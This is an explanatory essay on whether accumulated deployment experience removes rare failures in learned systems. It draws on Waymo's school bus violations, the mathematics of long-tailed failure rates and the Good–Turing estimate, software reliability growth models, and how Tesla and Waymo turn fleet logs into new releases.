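# Does accumulated deployment experience reduce rare failures in learned systems?

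## What deployment experience is and how failures are counted

Deployment experience is what a machine-learning system encounters and records while people use it, as opposed to the data its makers gathered before release. A fleet of driverless taxis adds to it with every mile and a chatbot with every conversation, and the companies behind them use the logs to improve later versions. The record of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, is a reason to be careful about expecting enough of this experience to remove a system's rare mistakes, even those a person would find easy to avoid. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and Waymo counts 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Yet its cars repeatedly drove past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing.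 Most of those violations came after the company said its software fix was fully in place, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Serious crashes and failures to stop for school buses have different causes, so the rate of serious crashes can be low even if the school bus problem persists.

### Why logs do not change a system by themselves

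A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes largely from numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules that somebody wrote. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains the fitting for language models, which produce text by predicting one word after another. The numbers, called weights or parameters, at first yield almost random guesses. In training, the model might have to complete a sentence such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", and the training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reflect the patterns in the text. The guesses become good over millions of sentences. Engineers train the models in driving software in the same general way, on driving data, and combine them with other parts. Waymo's cars, for instance, have a separate layer that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's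 *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

Once training ends, the weights usually stay fixed until the maker issues a new version. A self-driving car that passes a stopped bus on Monday has the same weights on Tuesday, as does every other car running that release. The same holds for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes an agent that resolves a difficult customer request today and starts from zero when the request comes back tomorrow. Providers update language models centrally, and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) estimates the interval between updates at weeks to months.

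A log entry has no effect on behaviour until someone acts on it. At Waymo, an automatic evaluator flags poor driving in the logs, the company generates better alternatives to train on, and engineers test the result in simulation. The new version reaches the road only after a safety review, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A failure can recur many times between the first log entry and that release. A release can also cause a regression, which is a failure in cases that the old version handled. The school bus problem began as a regression. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces it to an update that changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users.

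Makers have reasons to keep the weights fixed between releases. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes a memory system for agents and so have a stake in the alternative, list the cost of training infrastructure, the danger that new training erases old abilities (catastrophic forgetting), and the new safety evaluation that each update needs. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats lost certification as a bigger drawback than computing time, because benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one particular set of weights. For car makers, regulation is another reason. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) note in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the United Nations rules on automated driving adopted in June 2026 assume that the software will not learn inside the vehicle in ways that change its driving in real time. Some systems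 do adapt in use, either through online learning, which changes the weights repeatedly from current data, or through external memory, which lets a system look up stored notes while its weights stay the same.

### Counts, rates and exposure

A failure rate is a simple fraction:

failure rate = number of failures ÷ exposure

Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, such as miles driven, school buses encountered or questions answered. A rare failure is one that occurs in a very small share of exposures.

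A hypothetical fleet drives 10 million miles in its first year and has 20 failures, or 2 per million miles. In its second year it drives 50 million miles and has 50 failures, or 1 per million. Someone following the fleet in the news would hear of two and a half times as many failures, even though the risk per mile had halved.

Public failure counts often lack the exposure figures needed to calculate a rate. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* therefore warns that its counts are not adjusted for exposure, and that one company may report more crashes than another merely because it operates more vehicles for many more miles. The news about school buses has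 the same gap. NHTSA attributed "a majority" of the incidents to the period after the fix without giving the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) pointed out. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months when Waymo finished the fix, and the period since then is far longer, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if the rate had dropped a good deal. A lower rate would still fall short of the fix's purpose, which was to end the behaviour, but nobody can tell from "a majority" how much of the problem remains.

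Which measure of exposure is used matters as much as using one. Suppose that 4 of the invented fleet's failures in the first year, and 20 in the second, were cases of passing a stopped school bus. The rate of these failures is 0.4 per million miles in both years. Suppose also that the fleet moved into residential streets, and met 10,000 stopped buses in the first year and 100,000 in the second. The rate per stopped bus then fell by half, from 4 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. For a failure that can happen only in one kind of situation, the number of times the system met that situation is a better denominator than mileage, though it is usually harder to get.

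The number of failures is uncertain too, because people can count only the failures they learn about. NHTSA cautions that a manufacturer with good remote data from its vehicles may report more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints. The count also depends on what qualifies as a failure. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026, but not every incident leads to a citation. Waymo's own monitoring identified the earliest event in its recall report, which led to no citation. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it had a single media report. It still judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

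Small counts make failure rates more uncertain. Waymo's safety data page illustrates this with a school district where 300 of 1,000 pupils fail an exam. A class where 10 of 20 fail looks much worse than the district, but at the usual 95% confidence level the difference could be due to chance. If only 1 of 20 fails, the difference is statistically significant. Rare failures produce counts of about this size, even over enormous mileage.

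### Three claims about experience

People who say that a system gets safer with experience may mean that its total failure rate falls as use accumulates, that a particular failure goes away once the makers have seen it, or that failures of kinds nobody has yet seen become rarer. Splitting up the invented fleet shows how much these three claims can differ.

| Kind of failure | Year one (10 million miles) | Year two (50 million miles) |
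|---|---|---|
| Scraping a kerb | 12 (1.2 per million miles) | 10 (0.2 per million) |
| Passing a stopped school bus | 4 (0.4 per million) | 20 (0.4 per million) |
| Kinds not recorded in any earlier year | 4 (0.4 per million) | 20 (0.4 per million) |
| All failures | 20 (2.0 per million) | 50 (1.0 per million) |

The total failure rate has halved, but only because there are fewer kerb failures. The school bus failure was well known by the second year and still hasn't been fixed, and new kinds of failure appear as often per mile as before. Common failures make up most of the total, so a fall in the total is weak evidence about rare ones. A company can also fix every failure on its list without lowering the total, if each release introduces enough regressions.

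Even the claim about the total requires failure rates from several points in time, with the same definition of failure and similar driving conditions throughout. Waymo's 95% figure compares its cars with human drivers, so it doesn't show whether the cars have improved. Most of Waymo's safety research pools all its driverless miles across software releases, because smaller slices of data would weaken the statistics. That is a fair reason, but a pooled figure cannot show whether the failure rate fell as the miles accumulated.

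Testing whether a known failure has been fixed means looking at later encounters with the same situation, but it is not always obvious which situations count as the same. In the fault described in Waymo's recall report, the software determined that the car might be in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin in January 2026, after the fix. Another Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Whether experience fixed the problem depends partly on whether failures are classified by cause, as an engineer could reasonably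 do, or by outcome, as a parent at the bus stop would.

Failures of unseen kinds are the hardest to measure because no one has a list of them. Driving and conversation both have a long tail of many kinds of situations that are each very rare but together make up a noticeable share of exposure. The unseen mass is the probability that the next situation is of a kind the system has not met before. It should shrink as the system accumulates use in one operating domain, the set of places and conditions in which it is allowed to work, and it can grow again when the system is deployed in a new city. A new kind of situation need not end in failure, because a well-trained system may handle it correctly the first time. Experience could therefore help by making new kinds of situations rarer or by making the system better at handling them, but fixing known cases one at a time guarantees neither. Waymo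 writes that finding every edge case on the road is impossible, which is one of its reasons for testing in simulation.

### What makes a failure look simple

A simple-looking failure is a failure in a case that an ordinary competent person would find easy. Such a case may still be rare in the system's data, or hard to distinguish there from cases that call for a different response.

It takes one sentence to teach a person to stop when a school bus's red lights flash and to stay stopped. That person already knows what a school bus is for and why children might run into the road. A driving system has to produce the same behaviour from sensor readings, in which a stopped bus is a small part of all driving and may look like a bus that has merely pulled over. It must also reconcile this rule with others. Waymo designed its software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, which is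 reasonable but conflicted with staying stopped. That conflict caused a failure that looked elementary to bystanders.

"Easy" means easy for a competent person who is paying attention. People do not reliably meet this standard. In the Austin case, five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and a human gave the wrong answer about the signals.

Language models have the same uneven profile. They can excel in complex contexts and still fail at tasks such as counting objects, according to the International AI Safety Report as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. This may be partly because of the form in which models receive text. OpenAI notes that its models process text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. A question about the letters in a word is therefore less direct for a model than for a person who sees the letters. How hard people find a task is a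 good guide to which errors will shock them, but it is a poor guide to which errors more data will remove.

### Driving and language models as test cases

Driving offers the clearer record. Waymo owns the vehicles in its fleet, knows which software each one runs and logs what their sensors detect. Crashes leave physical evidence and can trigger reporting requirements, and miles driven give a rough common measure of exposure. Waymo argues that there is no substitute for driving without a human in the car, and it told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that more data and smarter models aren't a shortcut either. The company has an interest in this view, which would make its 15-year head start very valuable and mean that newer rivals need a lot of time and money to catch up.

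With language models, failures and exposure are both harder to count. Exposure might mean questions, conversations or completed tasks, and somebody has to judge whether an answer was wrong. Ordinary use gives some hints, such as whether a customer accepted a solution or a worker had to edit a draft. A model can also answer the same question differently at different times, so one correct reply does not prove that a failure has gone; the model may still fail that question three times in a hundred. Much of the data from their use also never becomes training data. OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on individuals' conversations unless they opt out, but by default it does not train on what its business customers send, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A failure that occurs only in one company's accounting workflow may therefore persist unless someone there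 reports it.

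## How quickly experience can remove rare failures: the mathematics

A simple mathematical model explains much of why experience removes common failures quickly and rare ones slowly. Each kind of situation i has probability p_i of occurring next. The system fails the first time it encounters each kind, and its makers then fix the problem immediately and permanently. Only new kinds cause failures, so the failure rate equals the unseen mass, which is the total probability of the kinds not yet encountered.

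The probability that kind i has not turned up in n exposures is (1 − p_i)^n, and the probability that it turns up next is p_i. Multiplying the two and adding up over all kinds gives the expected failure rate after n exposures:

R(n) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

A kind that makes up one exposure in 100 has a 37% chance of still being unseen after 100 exposures and almost no chance after 1,000. A kind that makes up one exposure in a million has a 99.9% chance of still being unseen after 1,000.

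The formula also appears in the theory of scaling laws, which are empirical formulas for how error falls as data, model size or computing power grows. Researchers at Baidu and OpenAI had found that error falls as a power of the amount of data. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest learner that shows this pattern. Hutter's learner memorises every labelled example and makes mistakes only on kinds of example it has not seen. Hutter concedes that this is "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, but believes that it captures a true reason for the pattern.

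### Estimating the unseen mass from a log

R(n) looks impossible to measure, because it depends on the probabilities of situations that have never occurred. Alan Turing and Irving Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good–Turing estimate needs only a count:

unseen mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ n

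Suppose a fleet logs 200 unusual road situations. Three common kinds account for 170 of them, nine kinds appear twice each, and twelve kinds appear once each. Dividing the twelve kinds seen only once by the 200 situations gives an estimated chance of about 6% that the next unusual situation will be of a kind not yet in the log.

Kind i appears exactly once in n exposures with probability n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the estimate's expected value, Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1), which is R(n − 1). The estimate is therefore exactly right on average for a log with one fewer entry, and in a long log the difference is negligible.

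The estimate's relative accuracy depends on the shape of the tail. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) reports that the estimate is accurate in relative terms for heavy tails, roughly those that follow a power law. It fails for geometric distributions, in which each kind is rarer than the last by a constant factor, and no other estimator works for every distribution. In practice, the estimate also depends on how someone sorts the log into kinds. If an engineer merged the twelve single sightings into four broader kinds with three sightings each, the estimate would drop from 6% to zero without any change on the road.

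### Long tails and short lists

How fast R(n) falls depends on how the probability is spread over the kinds. In a power-law tail, p_i is proportional to i^(−α), where α must be greater than 1 for the probabilities to add up to 1. If α is 2, the tenth most common kind is 100 times rarer than the most common one, and the hundredth is 10,000 times rarer. The closer α is to 1, the more of the total probability lies in very rare kinds.

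After n exposures, the system has almost certainly met the kinds whose probability is well above 1/n and has probably missed those well below it. The border lies where i^(−α) is about 1/n, which is at kind number n^(1/α). The unseen mass is roughly the total probability of the kinds beyond that border. Adding up i^(−α) from some kind number I onwards gives a sum proportional to I^(−(α−1)), and putting n^(1/α) in place of I gives:

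R(n) ∝ n^(−(1 − 1/α))

Hutter gets the same exponent from a more careful calculation. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth requires 10^(α/(α−1)) times as much exposure.

| α | R(n) falls as | Effect of doubling the exposure | Exposure needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 29% lower failure rate | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 21% lower | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.2 | n^(−1/6) | 11% lower | 1,000,000 times as much |

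These values of α are only illustrations. Starting from Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles, 100 times as much exposure would be about 27 billion miles, and a million times as much would be 271 trillion. Failures would also keep accumulating while the rate fell. At α = 2, a hundredfold increase in exposure cuts the failure rate tenfold but multiplies the total number of failures to date by ten.

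By contrast, if there are only m kinds of hazard, all equally likely, R(n) is (1 − 1/m)^n, or approximately e^(−n/m), which falls exponentially. With 100 hazards, about 230 exposures cut the failure rate tenfold, and another 230 cut it tenfold again. If the list is endless but the probabilities of the rarer hazards fall off quickly, the rate of improvement is in between. Hutter shows that the failure rate then falls roughly as 1/n, so a tenfold cut takes ten times the exposure.

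Koopman (2018) shows how much the number of kinds of surprise matters by comparing two hypothetical fleets of self-driving cars. Each fleet initially meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles and drives a billion test miles. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles. It sees every kind about ten times and, with luck, its engineers fix them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. It sees only 1% of them, and fixing all of those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

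The two fleets start with the same failure rate, so that rate doesn't predict how much each will gain from experience. Their logs would differ if they also recorded the surprises the cars handle correctly after a fix. Each log would hold about 1,000 surprises. Nearly all of the first fleet's would be repeats and nearly all of the second's would appear only once, so the Good–Turing estimate would be close to zero for the first fleet and about 99% for the second.

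*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum essay, takes the argument further and concludes that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails at all. That is too strong for the model, in which the failure rate keeps falling with exposure for any α above 1. However, the closer α is to 1, the more exposure each reduction requires. A company that can increase its exposure a hundredfold may get a useful improvement at α = 2, but at α = 1.2 the same increase only halves the failure rate.

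### When one sighting does not fix a failure

The calculation so far assumes that one sighting of a kind of failure is enough to fix it permanently. Suppose instead that the makers need k sightings of each kind. The kinds that remain unfixed are then mostly those with a probability below about k/n, rather than 1/n, and R(n) falls as (n/k)^(−(1 − 1/α)). The exponent is the same, but the failure rate at a given exposure is higher by a factor of about k^(1 − 1/α), which is about ten when α = 2 and k = 100.

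*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes this assumption about neural networks. The paper supposes that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, that how often these skills are used follows a power law, and that the network learns a skill once its training data contains a threshold number of examples of it. Its exponent for the effect of more data is the same as the one above.

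Fixes can also fail. If each attempt works with probability q and every new failure leads to another attempt, the system improves as though it had q times as much exposure. The effect is modest. With q = 0.5 and α = 2, the failure rate is about 1.4 times as high as with perfect fixes. The outcome is much worse if developers try to fix each kind of failure only once. A share 1 − q of the kinds then never gets fixed, and the failure rate levels off at that share of its starting value. If one fix in ten does not work, for example, further driving cannot bring the rate below a tenth of its starting value unless someone rechecks the old fixes.

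Retraining driverless cars on a known problem may not fix it. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites as evidence the failed attempt to train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. The cause may be end-to-end learning, in which one trained system handles everything from sensor data to driving, but Koopman calls that speculation.

Wrong labels increase the number of sightings needed. If a label may be wrong, as the remote worker's answer was in the Austin school bus case, a system cannot safely rely on one example and has to use the average or majority of several. Hutter finds that the power law still holds with noisy labels, but that they add an error that shrinks as 1/n or 1/√n, depending on how one measures error. The part of the error that comes from the noise itself remains however large n gets.

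Training on a mixture of common and rare cases can make matters worse. Training averages over many examples to find the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's weights next. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) point out that most driving examples contain almost no information about how to avoid a crash but add noise to this average. They prove that if a share ρ of the examples is safety-critical, an average over all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that counts only the critical examples. For events that make up one example in a million, that is at least a million times the variance. The proof assumes that the size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether it is critical, which they consider plausible early in training.

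A rough learning curve follows from the model, though Liu and Feng do not derive it. The useful signal from kind i is proportional to p_i, while the noise in an average over n examples shrinks as 1/√n, so the signal stands out only when n exceeds some multiple of 1/p_i². This moves the border to kind number n^(1/(2α)) and halves the exponent. At α = 2, cutting failures tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times the exposure instead of 100 times.

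Liu and Feng's first proposed remedy is to train on the critical examples alone, which would avoid much of this penalty. The hard part is choosing those examples. The system has to learn from near misses that it handled correctly as well as from crashes, and much of the drive before a recorded crash may contain nothing useful.

### Releases that add new faults

Real releases sometimes cause regressions, which the model leaves out, and a steady supply of these keeps the failure rate above zero. Suppose that every release removes 20% of the current failure rate and adds new faults worth 0.1 failures per million miles. A fleet that starts at 2 failures per million miles falls to 1.7, then 1.46, and eventually settles at 0.5, where each release removes as much as it adds. Even this is optimistic for a heavy tail, because the share that a release can remove shrinks once the common faults have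 gone.

Software engineers have long disagreed about how serious a problem bad fixes are. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, by Bishop and Bloomfield, treats the problem as limited. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ survives a time t of use with probability e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is λe^(−λt). This is largest when λ = 1/t, so no single fault can be expected to contribute more than 1/(et), where e ≈ 2.718, whatever its λ. A bad fix replaces one fault with a new one, for which t starts again from zero, but after enough further use the new fault has much the same limit as the old one.

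In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) are more worried. They point out that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only apparent way to regain confidence is to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

Both positions can be right, because the reassuring one depends on a long period of use since the last change. A company that releases new software every few weeks restarts that period with each release. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Koopman (2025) says that every software update to a driverless fleet may invalidate earlier experience.

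### Lessons that cover many kinds

The model's most pessimistic assumption is that each kind of failure must be learned separately. Learned systems generalise, meaning they apply what they learned from some examples to others they have not seen. A car that has learned to stop for a school bus on a wide road may well stop for one on a narrow road too.

The benefit of handling new kinds correctly at first sight depends on how this ability grows with experience. If a system handles a constant 90% of new kinds correctly, its failure rate is a tenth of what it would otherwise be, but the rate falls with the same exponent, so each further tenfold cut requires the same multiple of exposure as before. The exponent increases only if each kind learned helps the system handle more new kinds as experience accumulates. For example, suppose a system that has met the first I kinds can handle the first I^1.5.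 At α = 1.5, the exponent rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and a tenfold cut takes 100 times the exposure instead of 1,000 times.

Experiments on artificial data show that shared structure can have a large effect. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes data generated by layers of nested rules. A network can learn a rule once it has enough examples to detect the statistical pattern the rule produces. Learning the first layer simplifies the remaining problem, so the error stays high for a while and then drops steeply. Experiments with deep image-recognition networks confirmed this shape.

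It is unclear whether traffic has rules of this helpful sort. Koopman argues that many difficult situations are new combinations of ordinary things, and that small differences can reverse the correct response. A car at a stop sign on a fixed pole should stop, wait for any pedestrian who wants to cross, and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A system that treats the second case like the first has generalised wrongly. Hutter also leaves the question open, noting that the grouping of similar cases probably changes as data accumulates and that nobody had worked out how this affects the curve.

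### Evidence from conventional software

Software engineers tested parts of this model decades before deep learning. Their reliability growth models describe how a program's failure rate falls as people use it and programmers remove the faults that appear. Faults correspond to kinds, and running time to exposures. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, shows that many of these models belong to one family, in which each fault causes failures at its own rate until somebody removes it. If those rates follow a power law, the failure rate follows the growth law associated with Duane and Crow and falls with the same exponent as R(n). Littlewood's model has a finite number of faults, whose rates vary randomly from fault to fault. In one simple version, the failure rate eventually falls as 1/t², so running the program ten times as long makes the rate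 a hundred times lower.

The choice between these models therefore makes a large difference to long forecasts. The evidence for a heavy tail in conventional software comes mainly from a 1984 study by Adams of faults in IBM products. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults in the large systems Adams examined caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A single user would almost certainly never meet a given fault of this kind, but 5,000 installations would together meet it about once a year. Miller adds that the number of faults at each rate followed an inverse power of the rate, which is the pattern behind the Duane law. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, by Bishop and Bloomfield, instead cites research in which the rates follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form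 a bell curve.

Littlewood and Strigini also give an example of diminishing returns from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew 11.7-fold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew only 3.65-fold. In terms of R(n), the exponent is about 0.53, close to the α = 2 row of the table, and at that pace a tenfold improvement would take about 80 times the test time. This is one program, and the estimates come from a growth model, but Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing diminishing returns in their work.

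The forecast is more hopeful if a program has a finite number of faults. Bishop and Bloomfield conclude that N faults produce an expected failure rate of at most N/(et), since each contributes at most 1/(et). This limit falls tenfold for every tenfold increase in use. Most of the failure data they checked stayed within the limit over the long run, including data from telephone exchanges in the field. The exchanges became less reliable again when engineers installed them at new sites, apparently because new patterns of use exposed faults that earlier use had not.

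The limit, N/(et), is of little help when N is very large. Koopman's second fleet faces 100,000 kinds of surprise, so the limit stays above the fleet's starting failure rate until the fleet has driven about 37 billion miles.

### Evidence from cars and neural networks

The closest test for driverless cars used disengagements, which occur when a test car's automated driving hands over to the human driver or the driver takes control. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) fitted eight reliability growth models, including those of Duane and Littlewood, to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Correcting them for their past errors removed much of the bias, and the best estimate at the end of the period was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

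Growth models are useful for planning tests, but they are a poor basis for claims about serious failures. A forecast extrapolates from earlier versions, so if the latest change has made the software much worse, the forecast will not reflect this until the next failure. Disengagements are also a doubtful measure of danger. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that their number depends on the human supervisors as well as the software, and that supervisors sometimes intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when they should.

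With neural networks, researchers can set the frequencies themselves. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 1.4 in the notation used here. Each task was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even. The networks learned individual tasks rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average error fell smoothly as a power law. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but only for moderately rare cases. The rarest task still made up about one example in 17,000, far more common than the one-in-a-million events that concern Liu and Feng.

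The rule that a system either has or has not learned a kind is too crude for most of what language models do. Michaud and colleagues measured how well models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters predicted individual tokens. For some tokens, the error dropped suddenly at a particular model size, as expected if the larger models had acquired a single missing skill. For most tokens, it fell in several stages, which suggests that many skills contribute to a single prediction.

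The exponent may be too pessimistic as well. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the benefit of larger networks accurately but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training. These results all concern average prediction error, which is weak evidence about any particular rare failure.

None of these studies measures α for the failures of a driverless fleet or a chatbot in real use, so they don't show which row of the table applies. Measuring it would take a log of how often each kind of situation occurred and how much the system was used over the same period. Such data was scarce even for conventional software. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, notes that most collections of reported faults include no measure of usage, and that Adams had one only because IBM charged its customers by how much they used their machines.

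## From fleet logs to a new version: the steps and the measured returns

The tail model assumes that a system learns from every new kind of failure it meets. In a real fleet, a failure can improve the system only after it has passed through the data engine, the cycle of logging, selecting, labelling, retraining, testing and releasing. Some failures drop out at every step. Waymo and Tesla have described their data engines publicly, but their accounts are partly advertising and give few figures for these losses. A patent and some published datasets help show where the losses occur.

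To illustrate the losses, suppose residents close their street for a party by tying a rope between two lamp posts. Any attentive driver would stop, but a driverless car fails to detect the rope and drives into it at walking pace. The rope slips over the roof and the car continues to its destination.

### What the car records and uploads

In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, says that thirty seconds of input from a car's seven or eight cameras can come to about two billion tokens. The fleet produces more data than Tesla could store, so Tesla has to discard most of it. Elluswamy names three ways to choose what to keep: explicit triggers, small neural networks that look for particular scenes, and a running comparison between what the driving model predicted and what then happened.

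*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent filed in 2019, explains how the small networks could work. To get more pictures of tyres lying in the road, for example, engineers collect between a hundred and a thousand examples and run them through the neural network that the cars already use for driving. They then train a small classifier on the values in one of that network's intermediate layers and send it to the fleet over the air. In each car, the classifier scores new images for how likely they are to show a tyre, and the car uploads those that score above a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.7. The method needs little computing power because the classifier uses values that the driving network has already computed.

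Collecting images with triggers also has several gaps. Engineers need examples of an object, such as a rope, before they can build a trigger to find more, so they can't search for objects nobody has thought of. A car might store 50 to 100 classifiers but run only 20 to 40 at once. To avoid duplicates, a trigger may allow one upload every 30 minutes, and only after 20 minutes of driving. A classifier trained on few examples can also miss an object seen from an unusual angle. To address this last problem, the patent describes a server that can make every car passing a place upload images, whatever its classifier score, once enough cars have sent images from there. Tesla may not use all the options in the patent.

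### Silent failures

A silent failure is one that the system's own checks miss. In the rope example, the car predicted a clear road and then drove along it as planned, so the prediction matched the outcome. A trigger that reads the driving network's intermediate values can't detect the failure either if those values contain no trace of a rope.

A human driver can expose such errors. Tesla has used a "shadow mode", in which a network makes predictions as the car drives but does not control it. If the driver stops at the rope and the network would have driven on, the disagreement appears in the data. According to NVIDIA, engineers build a training set of difficult scenes from a log of the network's mistakes. When Tesla's software does control the car, a supervising driver can take over. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) describes a car that was passing too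 close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night until the person in the car intervened.

A driverless car has nobody to brake or take over, so Waymo loses a source of corrections just when the software starts doing all the driving. It relies instead on feedback from riders and communities, and on an automatic evaluator called the Critic. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". The Critic looks for problems ranging from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking.

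Waymo's driving software and its Critic may still miss some of the same hazards, because both derive, like the simulator, from one large model that Waymo calls its Foundation Model. For each role, Waymo trains a large version and then smaller ones that imitate it. The smaller Critics review the driving logs. Training for different tasks should lead the driver and the Critic to make different mistakes, but if the shared model represents thin ropes badly, both may miss the same rope. Waymo has not published how many known failures its Critic misses.

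The remaining source of reports is people outside the car. A resident has to see what happened, know whom to tell and give a time and place precise enough for the company to find the recording. Even a failure that alarms people can produce few reports. For example, NHTSA had one media report for its first school bus investigation.

### Searching for similar cases

Once one example of a rare case has been found, a second is much easier to find. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* reports that this kind of search produced tens of thousands of new examples when Tesla wanted its cars to recognise more kinds of stop sign. According to AIwire (2023), an early version of Tesla's software braked for parked cars because it predicted that they would pull out, and the company solved the problem by searching its fleet for similar cases.

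Published datasets give an idea of how much driving such searches discard. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's search for rare situations in logs covering 6,391,012 miles. An automatic search using rules and a language model that can read images kept 6,888 of those miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept 30% of that, leaving about 0.03% of the original driving. In *nuReasoning* (2026), engineers filtered the logs before an automatic evaluator processed more than 100,000 clips, and 44.3% of those clips were still normal driving. Experts accepted 81.72% of the clips that the evaluator passed.

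Both sets of figures show how many of the selected clips were really unusual, but not how many unusual events the search missed, which is what matters here. To estimate that number, people would have to watch a large random sample of the discarded footage, and an enormous one for one-in-a-million events.

Xu and colleagues' rules also depend on what the software has already detected. They sort driving into 11 categories, such as construction, cyclists, special vehicles and foreign objects in the road, using automatic labels for objects and their movements. A rope might count as a foreign object if the labelling software detected it, but otherwise the labels would show only an ordinary drive. One category consists of scenes that people picked by hand, which gets around the problem but does not scale to millions of miles.

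### Labelling and weighting

Labelling software works after the event, so unlike the software in the car, it can use later frames to interpret earlier ones, and people can correct the result. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reports that Tesla's team used more than 200 triggers to find places where object detection needed adjusting, but that Karpathy, who then led the team, did not say how much human effort the corrections took. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the dataset behind that work held six billion labelled objects in one million ten-second videos after seven rounds of shadow mode. The videos total about 2,800 hours, a small fraction of what the fleet must have driven.

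Labelling an object is simpler than labelling the right behaviour. Before Waymo can train on improved alternatives to flagged driving, it needs a way to judge which alternatives are better. Several responses to a rare event may be acceptable, so for part of the dataset described by Xu and colleagues, experts scored three possible five-second paths through each scene from 0 to 10. In the rope example, a labeller who mistook the rope for debris might mark a path around one of the lamp posts as good driving, and the next version would then learn to drive into closed streets.

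A correctly labelled clip may still have little influence on training. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used data in which 91.8% of the driving was lane keeping. A handful of rope clips would have little effect on a model trained on such data unless engineers showed them to it more often than ropes occur on the road. Engineers must judge how much more often, because a model trained on too many rope clips may start to brake for overhead cables and shadows, much as Tesla's early software braked for parked cars. Elluswamy calls such regressions a "whack-a-mole problem". Tesla tries to avoid them by training one large model on all the data at once, and relies on thorough testing to catch the rest.

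### Multiplying a rare event in simulation

Simulation can produce many variations of one recorded clip. An open-loop test compares the software's output with a recording, in which other road users don't react to that output. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car's actions change what happens next, so other drivers may brake when it swerves.

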